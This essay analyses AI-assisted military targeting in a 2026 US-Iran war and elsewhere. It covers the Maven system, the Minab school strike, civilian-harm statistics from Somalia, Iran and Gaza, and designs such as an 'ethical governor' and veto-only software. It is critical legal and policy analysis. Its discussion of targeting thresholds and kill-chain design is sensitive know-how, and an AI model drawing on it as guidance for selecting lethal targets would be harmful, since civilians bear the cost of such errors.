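In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made a sworn statement for a lawsuit against xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. Just Security quotes the officer as saying that Grok contributed to work in the Maven system that helped send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the war with Iran. That is an average of one target every 2.9 minutes.

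The average time officers had for each target depends on how many teams were reviewing targets at once, so a rate of one target every three minutes doesn't mean that each review took three minutes. The average is the number of teams multiplied by 5,760 minutes (four days) and divided by 2,000 targets. Five teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and 50 teams would have had almost two and a half hours.

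Some of the time that Maven saved may also have come from tasks other than verification, and an army can do those faster without checking the target less. At a Palantir conference in March, the same Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and suggested weapons and lines of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

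Analysts had prepared some of the files long before the war, so they may have spent days on a target that took minutes to process in 2026. But somebody has to recheck an old file shortly before the strike. Suppose, for illustration, that each recheck takes ten minutes. Rechecking 2,000 targets would then take 333 hours, or about 17 hours for a team of 20 analysts. Just Security reports that Maven let the military select ten times as many targets a day as before. Unless the number of people rechecking old files also grew, each file got less attention.

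An attacker can't reduce its duty to verify targets by hurrying. If the army did run out of time, its lawyers might argue that further checks were not feasible, but the army chose the pace itself. The duty also applies to the planners, who decide whether to strike 2,000 targets in four days or in eight.

One counterargument, based on military necessity, is that an army often cannot freely choose its pace. Surprise lasts only a few hours. Launchers move, commanders go into hiding, and missiles that survive the first day may kill soldiers and civilians on the second. Under Wolf's test, an army may count all of this as a disadvantage of waiting.

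The need for speed excuses a missing check only where waiting would have lost something. An army often cannot wait another hour to hit a launcher, but a storehouse on the edge of a naval base will still be there the next day. An army short of analysts can therefore strike the launcher first and recheck the storehouse before attacking it. An army that starts the war can also recheck its fixed targets before the first day.

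Commanders may also overestimate how much checks reduce military effectiveness. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Each of those mistakes used weapons and effort that the military could have directed at a real target. The study also found that as special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. That doesn't prove that the extra care caused the success, since better units may be better at both avoiding civilian harm and completing missions, but it counts against the idea that care and effectiveness usually conflict.

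### Whether better tools raise the standard

If a tool makes a check easy, the check becomes feasible, and under Wolf's test an army that has the tool must use it. The phrase "available technical means" supports the same conclusion. An army whose satellites photograph a town every week has a much weaker excuse for relying on an old picture than a militia with only one drone has.

The same rule applies to both sides in a war, though it may seem unfair that the richer side has to do more because it can. Armies might also avoid buying tools that would add to their duties. This seems unlikely for satellite pictures, which armies also need to hit their targets, but more likely for software that only looks for civilians.

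None of this obliges an army to use every new program. A program that makes more mistakes than the analysts it replaces is not a precaution. When a good program saves ten minutes, the army can use them to check the same target again or to find the next one. The law doesn't flatly forbid moving on to the next target, but an army that does so will struggle to argue that it had no time for a second check.

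### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, began telephoning parents to say that the school was closing and they should fetch their children. Within half an hour, at least two missiles hit the building. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had called the parents of her 22 pupils, and 14 of the children had already left. She died with the other eight in the prayer room, where the school had sent them because it seemed safer. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, collected these accounts from survivors, families and the press.

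Airwars counts between 157 and 168 dead, including 123 to 125 children. In April the local prosecutor withdrew an earlier count of 168 and gave a final figure of 156, which included a six-month-old fetus. Iranian authorities had told the *New York Times* in March that at least 175 people died, and CNN quotes a state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower counts are more reliable because the prosecutor's final count followed a longer investigation with DNA tests, and Airwars matched its names against independent sources.

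The Washington Post (2026) found that the school building was on an American target list, and Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the missile attack struck it directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound. The building had once been part of that compound. It was walled off between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that NPR reviewed. Reuters later found the school's website, which had photographs of the pupils, and its entry in a local business listing.

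A Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, summarised in CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the building stayed on the list. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Analysts had classed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

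Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven, an AI system made by Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That is correct as a matter of legal duty. But if the users thought Maven would catch old data, and Palantir thought that was the users' job, quite possibly nobody was checking for it.

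CNN's reporting makes the commanders look worse than Bloomberg's account does, though the two are compatible. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The 2019 note, which would have told commanders what had changed, never reached the main database, but they apparently went ahead despite receiving a more general warning that the intelligence was old.

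Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on an old picture was common, but that the first images and intelligence on a target are "just the start" of the work. A recent image would have shown the playground. A strike on the same building after dark would probably have killed far fewer people, even if no one had corrected the mistake.

### How much of it was AI

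In the first days after the strike on the Iranian school, many people suspected that an AI model had picked the target. By 18 March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign were saying that people had made the mistake, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Crootof agreed in April. She thinks bad data probably led to the strike and that the main fault lay in how the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not AI played a part. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to prevent this kind of error under its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, but it eliminated their positions under Hegseth.

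The findings reported in September complicate her argument a little, since investigators did list reliance on AI among the causes. But expecting Maven to do a job that its maker says it doesn't do is a fault in the targeting process, so her main point still holds. Her account of the staff cuts is less complete. The school had been separate from the base since 2016 at the latest, yet nobody caught the error in the file or read the 2019 note in the years when those specialists were in post. They might still have caught the error before a strike.

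An old database entry can mislead people without any AI, as the mistake in Belgrade showed. Maven seems to have added speed and a false sense that something was checking the files. If there had been fewer targets on the first morning, someone might plausibly have looked at this building again before the military attacked it, but no published evidence settles this.

### A mistake, a violation or a crime

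A reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the duty to verify, but an unreasonable one made because the attacker skipped a feasible check does, even if he sincerely believed he was attacking a base. On that basis, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty concluded in March that the United States had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions.

Later reporting has strengthened their case. The drone crew in Kabul in 2021 was following a car it believed was about to attack an airport. The building in Minab, by contrast, had stood in the same place for years, and no one has suggested that it posed an imminent threat. The best defence is that a commander with 1,000 targets has to trust his intelligence agencies. That is usually true, but the defence is weak if the agencies' own system was warning him that the intelligence was old.

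A war crime requires more than an unreasonable mistake. Human Rights Watch says the person must have acted deliberately or recklessly, while Crootof says criminal liability should require that someone acted wilfully. These two standards may be similar, because the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness but not negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court refers to "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, which is harder to prove.

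There is no public evidence that anyone knew the building was a school and attacked it anyway. Recklessness is more plausible because of the alerts, since a commander who overrides a warning about a particular building knowingly takes a risk. If the same warning appeared on most Iranian targets, it was weaker evidence about this one, but it also gave the commander a reason to distrust the whole list. A prosecutor would need to know what the alerts contained and who dismissed them. The officer who approved the strike may not have seen any alerts if a commander who had never heard of Minab had already decided to ignore them.

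The United States can be responsible as a state even if no individual is guilty. One part of its government knew in 2019 that the site had changed, while another part kept the old entry. The officer on duty that morning may have had no way to connect that knowledge to the entry, but the government had seven years to do so. Human Rights Watch says a state that violates the law of war must make full reparation, including compensation. Crootof points out that individual victims have no guarantee of receiving it, even when a state is held responsible, and that those harmed by a lawful accident have no claim. She proposes a scheme to compensate civilians in both situations.

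Much of what can be concluded about the Minab attack depends on an investigation that the Pentagon has not released. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, but he would not accept responsibility and described the site as an active Revolutionary Guards base. Trump did not concede until July that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible".

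Lawmakers said the investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April. Cohen found that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review and was delayed because it had to examine failures going back years. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress wanted the report released. Associated Press (2026) noted that after more than 120 days the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the report had been nearly finished for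 months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

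## What the record shows about harm to civilians

A single strike, even one as bad as Minab, can't show whether AI targeting makes war more dangerous for civilians, because armies without AI have also bombed the wrong building. That takes casualty counts from many strikes, and the answer can depend on whether they measure deaths per strike or total deaths. Suppose a tool helps an air force kill 30% fewer civilians per strike but also finds so many targets that the air force strikes twice as often. Total civilian deaths would then rise by 40%. People who argue that AI spares civilians usually mean deaths per strike, while critics tend to look at the total.

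### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the US military brought Maven's computer vision, which picks out people and vehicles in drone video, to an airbase in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes that date from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and splits Airwars' records of alleged US strikes into the two years before it and the two years after. Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis on 18 November. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

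| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in that rate accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths.

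The rise in harm per strike is also statistically weak. The earlier rate of one in seven represents about nine strikes, and the later rate of one in five represents about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The records have some problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people recording strikes changed partway through the later period. The same page estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. Shabibi's analysis counts at least 104 in four years alone, which suggests that it includes some strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. Official figures are no substitute, as Airwars believed the true toll might be as much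 as 6,800% higher than US Africa Command admitted (The Intercept, 2020).

### The rules had already changed

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so Obama's near-certainty standard no longer applied there. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that for most of Obama's presidency, the military could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if officials judged them a threat to the United States. Under the new directive, Africa Command could kill anyone it deemed a member. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

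Those changes could explain the whole pattern even if Maven had no effect. More people qualified as targets, which would mean more strikes, and weaker protection for bystanders would mean more deaths per strike. An Airwars tally shows strikes rising from 14 a year under Obama to a record 29 in 2017. Maven arrived near the end of that year, so Shabibi's "before" period mixes 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would separate its effect from the directive's somewhat better, but would leave very few strikes to compare.

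Maven might also have contributed, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, but it is hard to say how much it could have done at that stage. According to Manson, the first models detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

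Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The analysis is evidence against the claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian deaths, but only weak evidence that Maven caused the rise. It also can't rule out a small protective effect hidden by looser rules.

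### The van in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, but the Maven software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle.

A 35-year-old man named Barakat was in that vehicle. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving home with coffee and pumpkin seeds. The attack blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. It killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The US military rejected his claim of harm, then opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

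Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but it couldn't identify the people inside. If Barakat's account is right, better detection helped to kill two farm workers whom a less capable system might have missed. The same alert might have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had been full of fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi. In either case, the alert would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy.

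The public seldom learns that software was used in a particular attack. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes what may have been the US military's first public statement that it had used AI in individual strikes. Months later, in a report on civilian harm, the military found it "more likely than not" that one strike had killed two civilians. That finding doesn't show whether the software, the people using it or the choice of weapon was at fault.

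### Iran and Gaza

Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the 2026 war, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*. Other counts vary widely. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) gives the lowest civilian figure. HRA, CIVIC and Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) counted at least 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March, including at least 217 children. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* gives a range of 1,030 to 2,362 and attributes the uncertainty to the internet blackout, restrictions on journalists, and the condition of the bodies, about 40% of which were initially unidentifiable.

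None of these figures measures the effect of AI alone. Israel was also bombing Iran, so not all the deaths resulted from US strikes, let alone from Maven. According to Foreign Policy in Focus, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, so there are hardly any US strikes without it to use for comparison.

The strikes in Iran caused fewer recorded deaths per strike than those in Somalia before Maven, but this does not by itself show that AI targeting reduced harm to civilians. Dividing 1,700 deaths by 13,500 strikes gives about 0.13 deaths per strike in Iran, a third of the earlier rate in Somalia, and the American rate would be lower still without Israel's share of the deaths. The low figure could reflect the choice of targets, since many in Iran were launchers, naval bases and other military sites, while the strikes in Somalia were aimed at an insurgent group. It could also reflect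 deaths that nobody could record during the blackout. The two tallies may also use different definitions of a "strike".

Gaza's death toll has a similar problem. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, Israel's own military data indicated that 83% of the people its forces had killed there by May 2025 were civilians. In Hengaw's count for Iran the civilian share is 13.5%. Armies used AI targeting in both wars, so it can't by itself explain a sixfold difference. (The two shares also depend on how each source decided who was a fighter.)

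In Gaza, Israel used Lavender and other programs to find targets. At about the same time, it doubled the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike, according to the *New York Times*, and bombed a crowded territory on a very large scale. The Arab Reform Initiative's essay argues that AI amplified failures it had not caused, partly by producing in a month as many targets as people had once produced in a year.

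That is plausible, but it depends on what Israel would have done without the software. If the military would have run out of targets and slowed down, the software caused many deaths. If it would have bombed whole neighbourhoods with less information, the software may have caused few additional deaths, or even prevented some. The officers' accounts of superiors demanding more targets are consistent with either possibility, though they show that the pressure to keep striking came from people.

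### The case that AI spares civilians

The best argument for these tools is that crews often kill civilians they never saw. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, proposes software that monitors the area around a target and sends an alert when someone walks into it, because operators focused on the target may miss a passer-by. Another proposed program would compare the latest images with those used to make the original estimate of civilian harm. It might detect additional cars outside a building, a sign that more people were inside.

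Palantir engineers described a program for finding civilian sites near a target in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Before a strike, the program searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of the target. It always checks the US military's No Strike List of protected sites. Because that list can be out of date, a commander can add phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid workers. AI can also flag people moving through the area, and the operator confirms or rejects each detection. The user chooses the distance and the additional data, so the check may be thorough or perfunctory.

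A detector that misses people can also lead an officer to believe an area is empty when it isn't. If it spots each person near a building 30% of the time, independently of the others, it will miss both people in a yard of two 49% of the time, and the officer will see an empty yard. Newer models are presumably much better, but smoke, roofs and darkness still hide people. The absence of an alert is therefore a much weaker reason to fire than an alert is to wait.

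David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, supports such tools but told the magazine that restrictive policy, not a lack of intelligence, had been the main constraint there. He recalled that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. A tool that provided this assurance sooner would let planners strike more often. Lauren Spink of CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in conflict, thinks AI could improve militaries' records but sees a tension between speed and a thorough assessment of who is nearby.

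The other promised benefit is more precise strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that a strike can count as precise if it hits its intended target. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that US strikes on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa in April 2025 killed 80 civilians, by the US military's own later count, and that most of the dead were port staff. The port was the intended target, so better aim would not have saved the people who worked there. Precision helps protect civilians near a target if the commander has chosen the right target and a small enough bomb.

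### What a 97% saving measures

The Pentagon has also developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, described in the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The layer adds information about civilians to the map that commanders use to plan operations and choose targets. A defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection".

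The Center also built a prototype AI assistant that analyses civilian data. In an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, a version connected to Maven cut by 97% the time civil affairs staff took to validate this data. That result covers one task in one exercise. The saving came from the assistant, although people sometimes credit it to the civilian environment layer.

If staff validate a hospital's location in 18 minutes instead of ten hours, they may get it to a commander before an attack rather than after. But the faster work protects nobody if the location is wrong, if the officer choosing targets never looks at that part of the map, or if the officer sees the hospital and strikes anyway. An exercise involves no actual civilians, so it cannot measure whether the speed saves lives. Shoker and Dorsey worry that work on civilian protection is being drawn into the push to save time. The department's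 report gives some support to this worry, since it describes the benefit as freeing staff for other tasks.

Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine about a case in which information did change a decision. In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when fighters in the buildings below attacked an American convoy. He believed the law allowed him to bomb them, but he and his wingman held back because the bombs would also have destroyed neighbouring buildings. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. A map of civilian homes could give a distant planner the same information, but the planner would still have to be willing to wait.

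### Fewer people to use the warnings

As the Center developed these tools, the Pentagon was dismantling it. The Center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The department calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, though its own figures imply more than three-quarters. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that two defence officials confirmed in July 2026 that staffing had not recovered, and said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Central Command's own civilian harm team went from ten people to one.

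The Pentagon also stopped building a database of civilian harm. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that in February 2025, before the project ended, the database had been on track for initial use that October. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran.

Outside groups have supplied some of the missing information. The US military accepted that it had killed civilians in three incidents in Yemen in 2025, all of which Airwars had referred to it. If the military depends on outside groups to learn whom it has killed, it has little basis for claiming that its software is making strikes safer.

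### A fair comparison

To settle the matter, investigators would have to compare civilian harm per strike with and without the tool, under the same rules of engagement and with similar targets, weapons and surroundings. Otherwise, a tool that found a thousand radar stations to strike in empty desert would lower the average harm per strike without reducing the number of civilians harmed. Investigators would also need to know what the tool contributed to each attack, and to count casualties in the same way whether or not it was used.

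The record should also include strikes that commanders called off. A warning that works may not show up in a casualty count, because the attack never happens. If commanders with the civilian environment layer cancelled or delayed more strikes than commanders without it, and later checks confirmed that civilians had been present, that would be direct evidence of protection. The comparison also has to include the number of strikes.

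Based on figures from Somalia, investigators would need roughly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in seven strikes harming civilians to one in five, by the usual statistical standard. Measuring deaths is even harder because a few attacks can account for much of the total. In a campaign of more than 1,000 strikes in Yemen, attacks on Ras Isa and a detention centre caused 148 of the civilian deaths the United States acknowledged.

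The Iran war had more than enough strikes to compare those made with and without Maven, but almost none were made without it. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), every US combatant command now uses the system, so a clean comparison for Maven as a whole is probably no longer possible. The military could still test Maven's newer parts. It could introduce the civilian environment layer at a few headquarters at a time, in random order, keep the rules of engagement the same everywhere, and have people outside the chain of command count the dead.

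## Whether software can apply the legal categories

Most of the tools described so far search for targets and leave the legal judgments to whoever reads the results. Some engineers and lawyers would rather build the law's limits into the software, so that it keeps a man like Yusuf off the target list or warns the officer who opens his file.

The idea comes from an argument about autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that armed robots might one day behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, partly because a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. One can make a similar case for software that only gives advice. That case holds only if people can state the rules precisely enough for a computer, the software has the facts that the rules refer to, it makes fewer mistakes than people do, and commanders act on its output.

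### The conditions, and the trouble with each

Software already applies some bodies of law. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives the example of TurboTax, which reliably works out what an American owes in tax (*Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, Lieber Institute, 2022). But tax law mostly tells people which sums to add, while the law of war uses words such as "feasible", "direct" and "excessive". Lawyers still disagree about whether an armed group's cook is a civilian, and a programmer would have to choose an answer before they agree.

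An army already picks a definition whenever it labels training data, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Deeks thinks writing code could force officials to settle such questions before fighting starts, with more of the government taking part. They may still choose a bad definition, which the software would then apply to every file.

Getting the facts is a bigger problem. Arkin's team assumed that machines would eventually be able to tell fighters from civilians in the confusion of battle. No sensor detects a continuous combat function, so the software has to infer one from records. A soldier at a checkpoint can't see it either, but can stop Yusuf's van, find the spanners and ask him what he was doing at the watched building.

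Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that machine-learning models produce statistical inferences, so some error is unavoidable. People also make mistakes, and the argument only requires software to do better than they do. A harder objection to answer is that a program can repeat the same error across many cases at once. An analyst who wrongly suspects repairmen endangers the few whose files he reads, but a program with the same fault may list every repairman in the region as a target on the same night.

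Commanders may also ignore the result, as they reportedly did with the alerts before the strike on the school in Minab. Officers who see a warning on most files learn to click past it, and an officer who sees no warning may take that as approval. Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but a commander can still go ahead despite a warning.

### From painted crosses to value judgements

How much a computer could contribute depends on the legal category.

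| Category | What software could establish | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protected sites | Whether a target is at or near a listed hospital or school | Sites that nobody has listed |
| Emblems | Whether a red cross, crescent or crystal is in the picture | Emblems that are hidden, unlit or misused |
| Surrender | Raised hands, a white flag, a dropped weapon | The meaning of an ambiguous gesture |
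| Membership | Contacts, movements, past acts | Whether someone has a lasting combat role |
| Direct participation | What someone did, where and when | What the act was designed to do |
| Proportionality | Roughly how many civilians an attack may kill | Whether that number is excessive |

Software can identify protected fixed sites, such as hospitals, with little more than a map and an up-to-date list. However, a hospital can lose its protection, after a warning, if fighters use it to attack the enemy. A program that blocked every strike on a listed site would therefore be stricter than the law, but this does little harm if the program only pauses the process until a person has reviewed the target.

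The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect. Their fixed shapes and colours suit image recognition, but Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting algorithms fail to recognise them because developers train these systems mostly on footage of combat and lawful targets. It infers this from the kind of data available and reports no test of an actual system, so the failure is plausible but unproven. If the argument is right, aid workers are in particular danger, because a program that has learned what fighters do could mistake aid workers' behaviour for theirs. Aid workers travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, keep their supplies in guarded compounds, and talk regularly to armed groups to avoid being shot at.

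Just Security recommends that the Pentagon fail any program that recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present, and that the ICRC help set standards for the training data. The article's own cases show how little this test would cover, though it seems an easy improvement. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded water jugs into a car, much as Zemari Ahmadi had done in Kabul. Just Security suspects that software trained to find car bombs may have flagged both cars, but says it is impossible to know how the attackers selected them. As far as anyone has reported, neither car carried an emblem. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in April 2024 was clearly marked, but with the charity's own logo, not one of the three protected emblems. To recognize such convoys, a program would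 have to learn the logos of every aid group in the area.

An emblem is a good reason to stop, but an officer can't conclude anything from its absence, since most civilians and schools don't have one. Fighters might also misuse a red cross, though the law forbids it. A program that stops for every red cross will sometimes delay an attack on those fighters, but ignoring the emblem because of possible abuse would endanger every ambulance.

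Surrender has visible signs too, though the dispute over the two men waving from the wreckage in the Caribbean shows that people can see a gesture and disagree about what it means. Membership depends on a role that may leave no visible sign. For direct participation, software could help establish the likely harm and its cause, for example by matching the time of a message to the time of an attack. Belligerent nexus is harder to establish because it depends on what an act is designed to do. Two men digging beside a road at night look the same in pictures whether they are mending a water pipe or burying a bomb, at least until they take something out of their van.

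Proportionality combines an estimate with a value judgement. Software can estimate how many people are in Yusuf's building and how far a bomb's fragments will fly. It can't determine how many of his neighbours' deaths would be justified by killing a mortar commander, because that can't be measured. If the program has a limit of five civilian deaths, a person chose that number. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), written about autonomous weapons, warns that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding.

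### The ethical governor

Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" in 2009 with US Army funding and ran it in a simulator. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that controls an armed drone and the drone's weapons, and it blocks any attack that breaks a coded rule.

When the control program proposes an attack, the governor turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It also receives a certainty *λ* that the target is a combatant, which must reach a threshold *τ* that people set before the mission. Some of the coded rules are prohibitions, taken from the law of war or the mission's orders. Others are obligations, which come from the orders and say what the drone must attack. Finally the governor tries different weapons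 and release points to find the least harmful combination, and compares the expected harm *H* with a limit *L* that rises with the target's importance. The drone may attack only if

- *λ* ≥ *τ*,
- no prohibition applies,
- at least one obligation applies, and
- *H* ≤ *L*.

The drone holds fire by default, so it does not attack a target unless ordered to, even if no rule protects that target. When the certainty is too low, the drone can go back for a better look.

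In one simulation, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

In both simulations the drone had already identified the enemy correctly, so they show that the rules work once someone has settled the hardest question, which is who the enemy is. Yusuf's score of 0.83 would pass a threshold of 0.8. The software would then apply the remaining rules, which check whether he lived near a hospital but not whether he was a fighter.

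The coded rules also differ from the law they represent. The law protects a cultural site, whereas the governor forbids attacks on anything near one. Its harm limits come from a table with five levels of target importance, and the highest level permits even "high" civilian harm. The team described the values as hypothetical, but any such table has the weakness that whoever rates a target as a five has already made most of the proportionality judgement.

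The arrangements for overriding it are more useful. An operator must accept responsibility before the mission, and anyone changing the rules that encode the law of war needs a second person's permission. If changing the threshold had also required a second person's permission, the commander who wanted more targets could not have lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8 on his own.

### Predictions that a lawyer checks

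Deeks (2020), in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, expects armies to rely heavily on predictive algorithms, but her proposal is more modest than Arkin's because lawyers, not software, would apply the law. Lawyers and programmers would first decide which rules matter for an operation and which facts bear on them. Programmers would then code those facts as features and train the program on past cases. The program would predict, for example, that a person is a fighter, and give a confidence level. A military lawyer would decide whether the person meets the legal test and advise the commander. Deeks also suggests setting the program to show only high-confidence predictions.

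The main advantage is that an army could later reconstruct why it acted, which is difficult when an officer relied on a hunch. But the lawyer at the end of the process can do little if the features were poor. For example, Deeks lists what a program might consider when predicting whether someone is an imperative threat to security, a test armies use for detention. The list includes hostile acts and past detentions, but also associations, tribal relationships and communications networks, which are much like the affiliations that Melzer rejects as grounds for membership. An army can release someone it detained by mistake, so reusing a detention program's features to choose targets would be much riskier.

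Showing only confident predictions, like raising the threshold, wouldn't remove the teachers on the mislabelled payroll. It could also hide something the officer needs to see. If a second program had found weak signs that Yusuf was a tradesman, the filter would hide them.

### Software that may only object

A stricter design lets software veto a target or warn about it but never nominate one. People draw up the list, and the program checks it for targets that should be removed. If the program wrongly flags a target, the army loses time or a real target. A civilian the program misses is no worse off than without it, as long as people check just as carefully as before.

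Analysts may become less careful when they have a veto program to rely on. Suppose analysts working alone catch 60% of the civilians on a list, and a veto program catches 40% of those they miss. Together they catch 76%. If the analysts relax because they have the program and catch only 30%, the combined figure falls to 58%, which is less than the analysts caught alone.

An army could also use the tool to find targets. If the program checks a whole city's records and flags objections to most of the names, the remaining names are, in effect, a target list. To prevent this, the army would have to run it only on targets that people had already proposed for other reasons.

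The veto program, like a human reviewer, needs evidence that the first program did not use. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. A veto program that uses the same records as the others will make the same mistakes.

Yusuf's case poses a further difficulty because nothing marks him as protected. He has no emblem, and his flat isn't on a list of hospitals. A program that looks only for signs of protection would find none and flag no problem.

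### Yusuf's file, with the default reversed

A better design would require the army to justify attacking a person. Each person's file would start with the status "protected civilian", and no score could change it. To propose someone as a target, an analyst would have to choose a legal ground, either a continuous combat function or direct participation in hostilities at the time of the attack, and supply separate evidence for each of its elements. The software could search for that evidence and for anything that contradicted it, but could not combine the results into a single score.

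| Question | What the file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does he belong to the armed wing? | Calls from members whose generators have failed | Not shown |
| Does he have a lasting role in it? | Months of night visits, nearly all during power cuts | Not shown, since repairs explain them |
| Does that role involve fighting? | Nothing | Not shown |
| Does he still hold it? | Nothing | Not shown |
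| Is he taking a direct part now? | Tuesday's message about two armoured vehicles | Out of date, purpose unclear |
| Is he the person in the flat? | A phone registered to his brother-in-law | Not confirmed |

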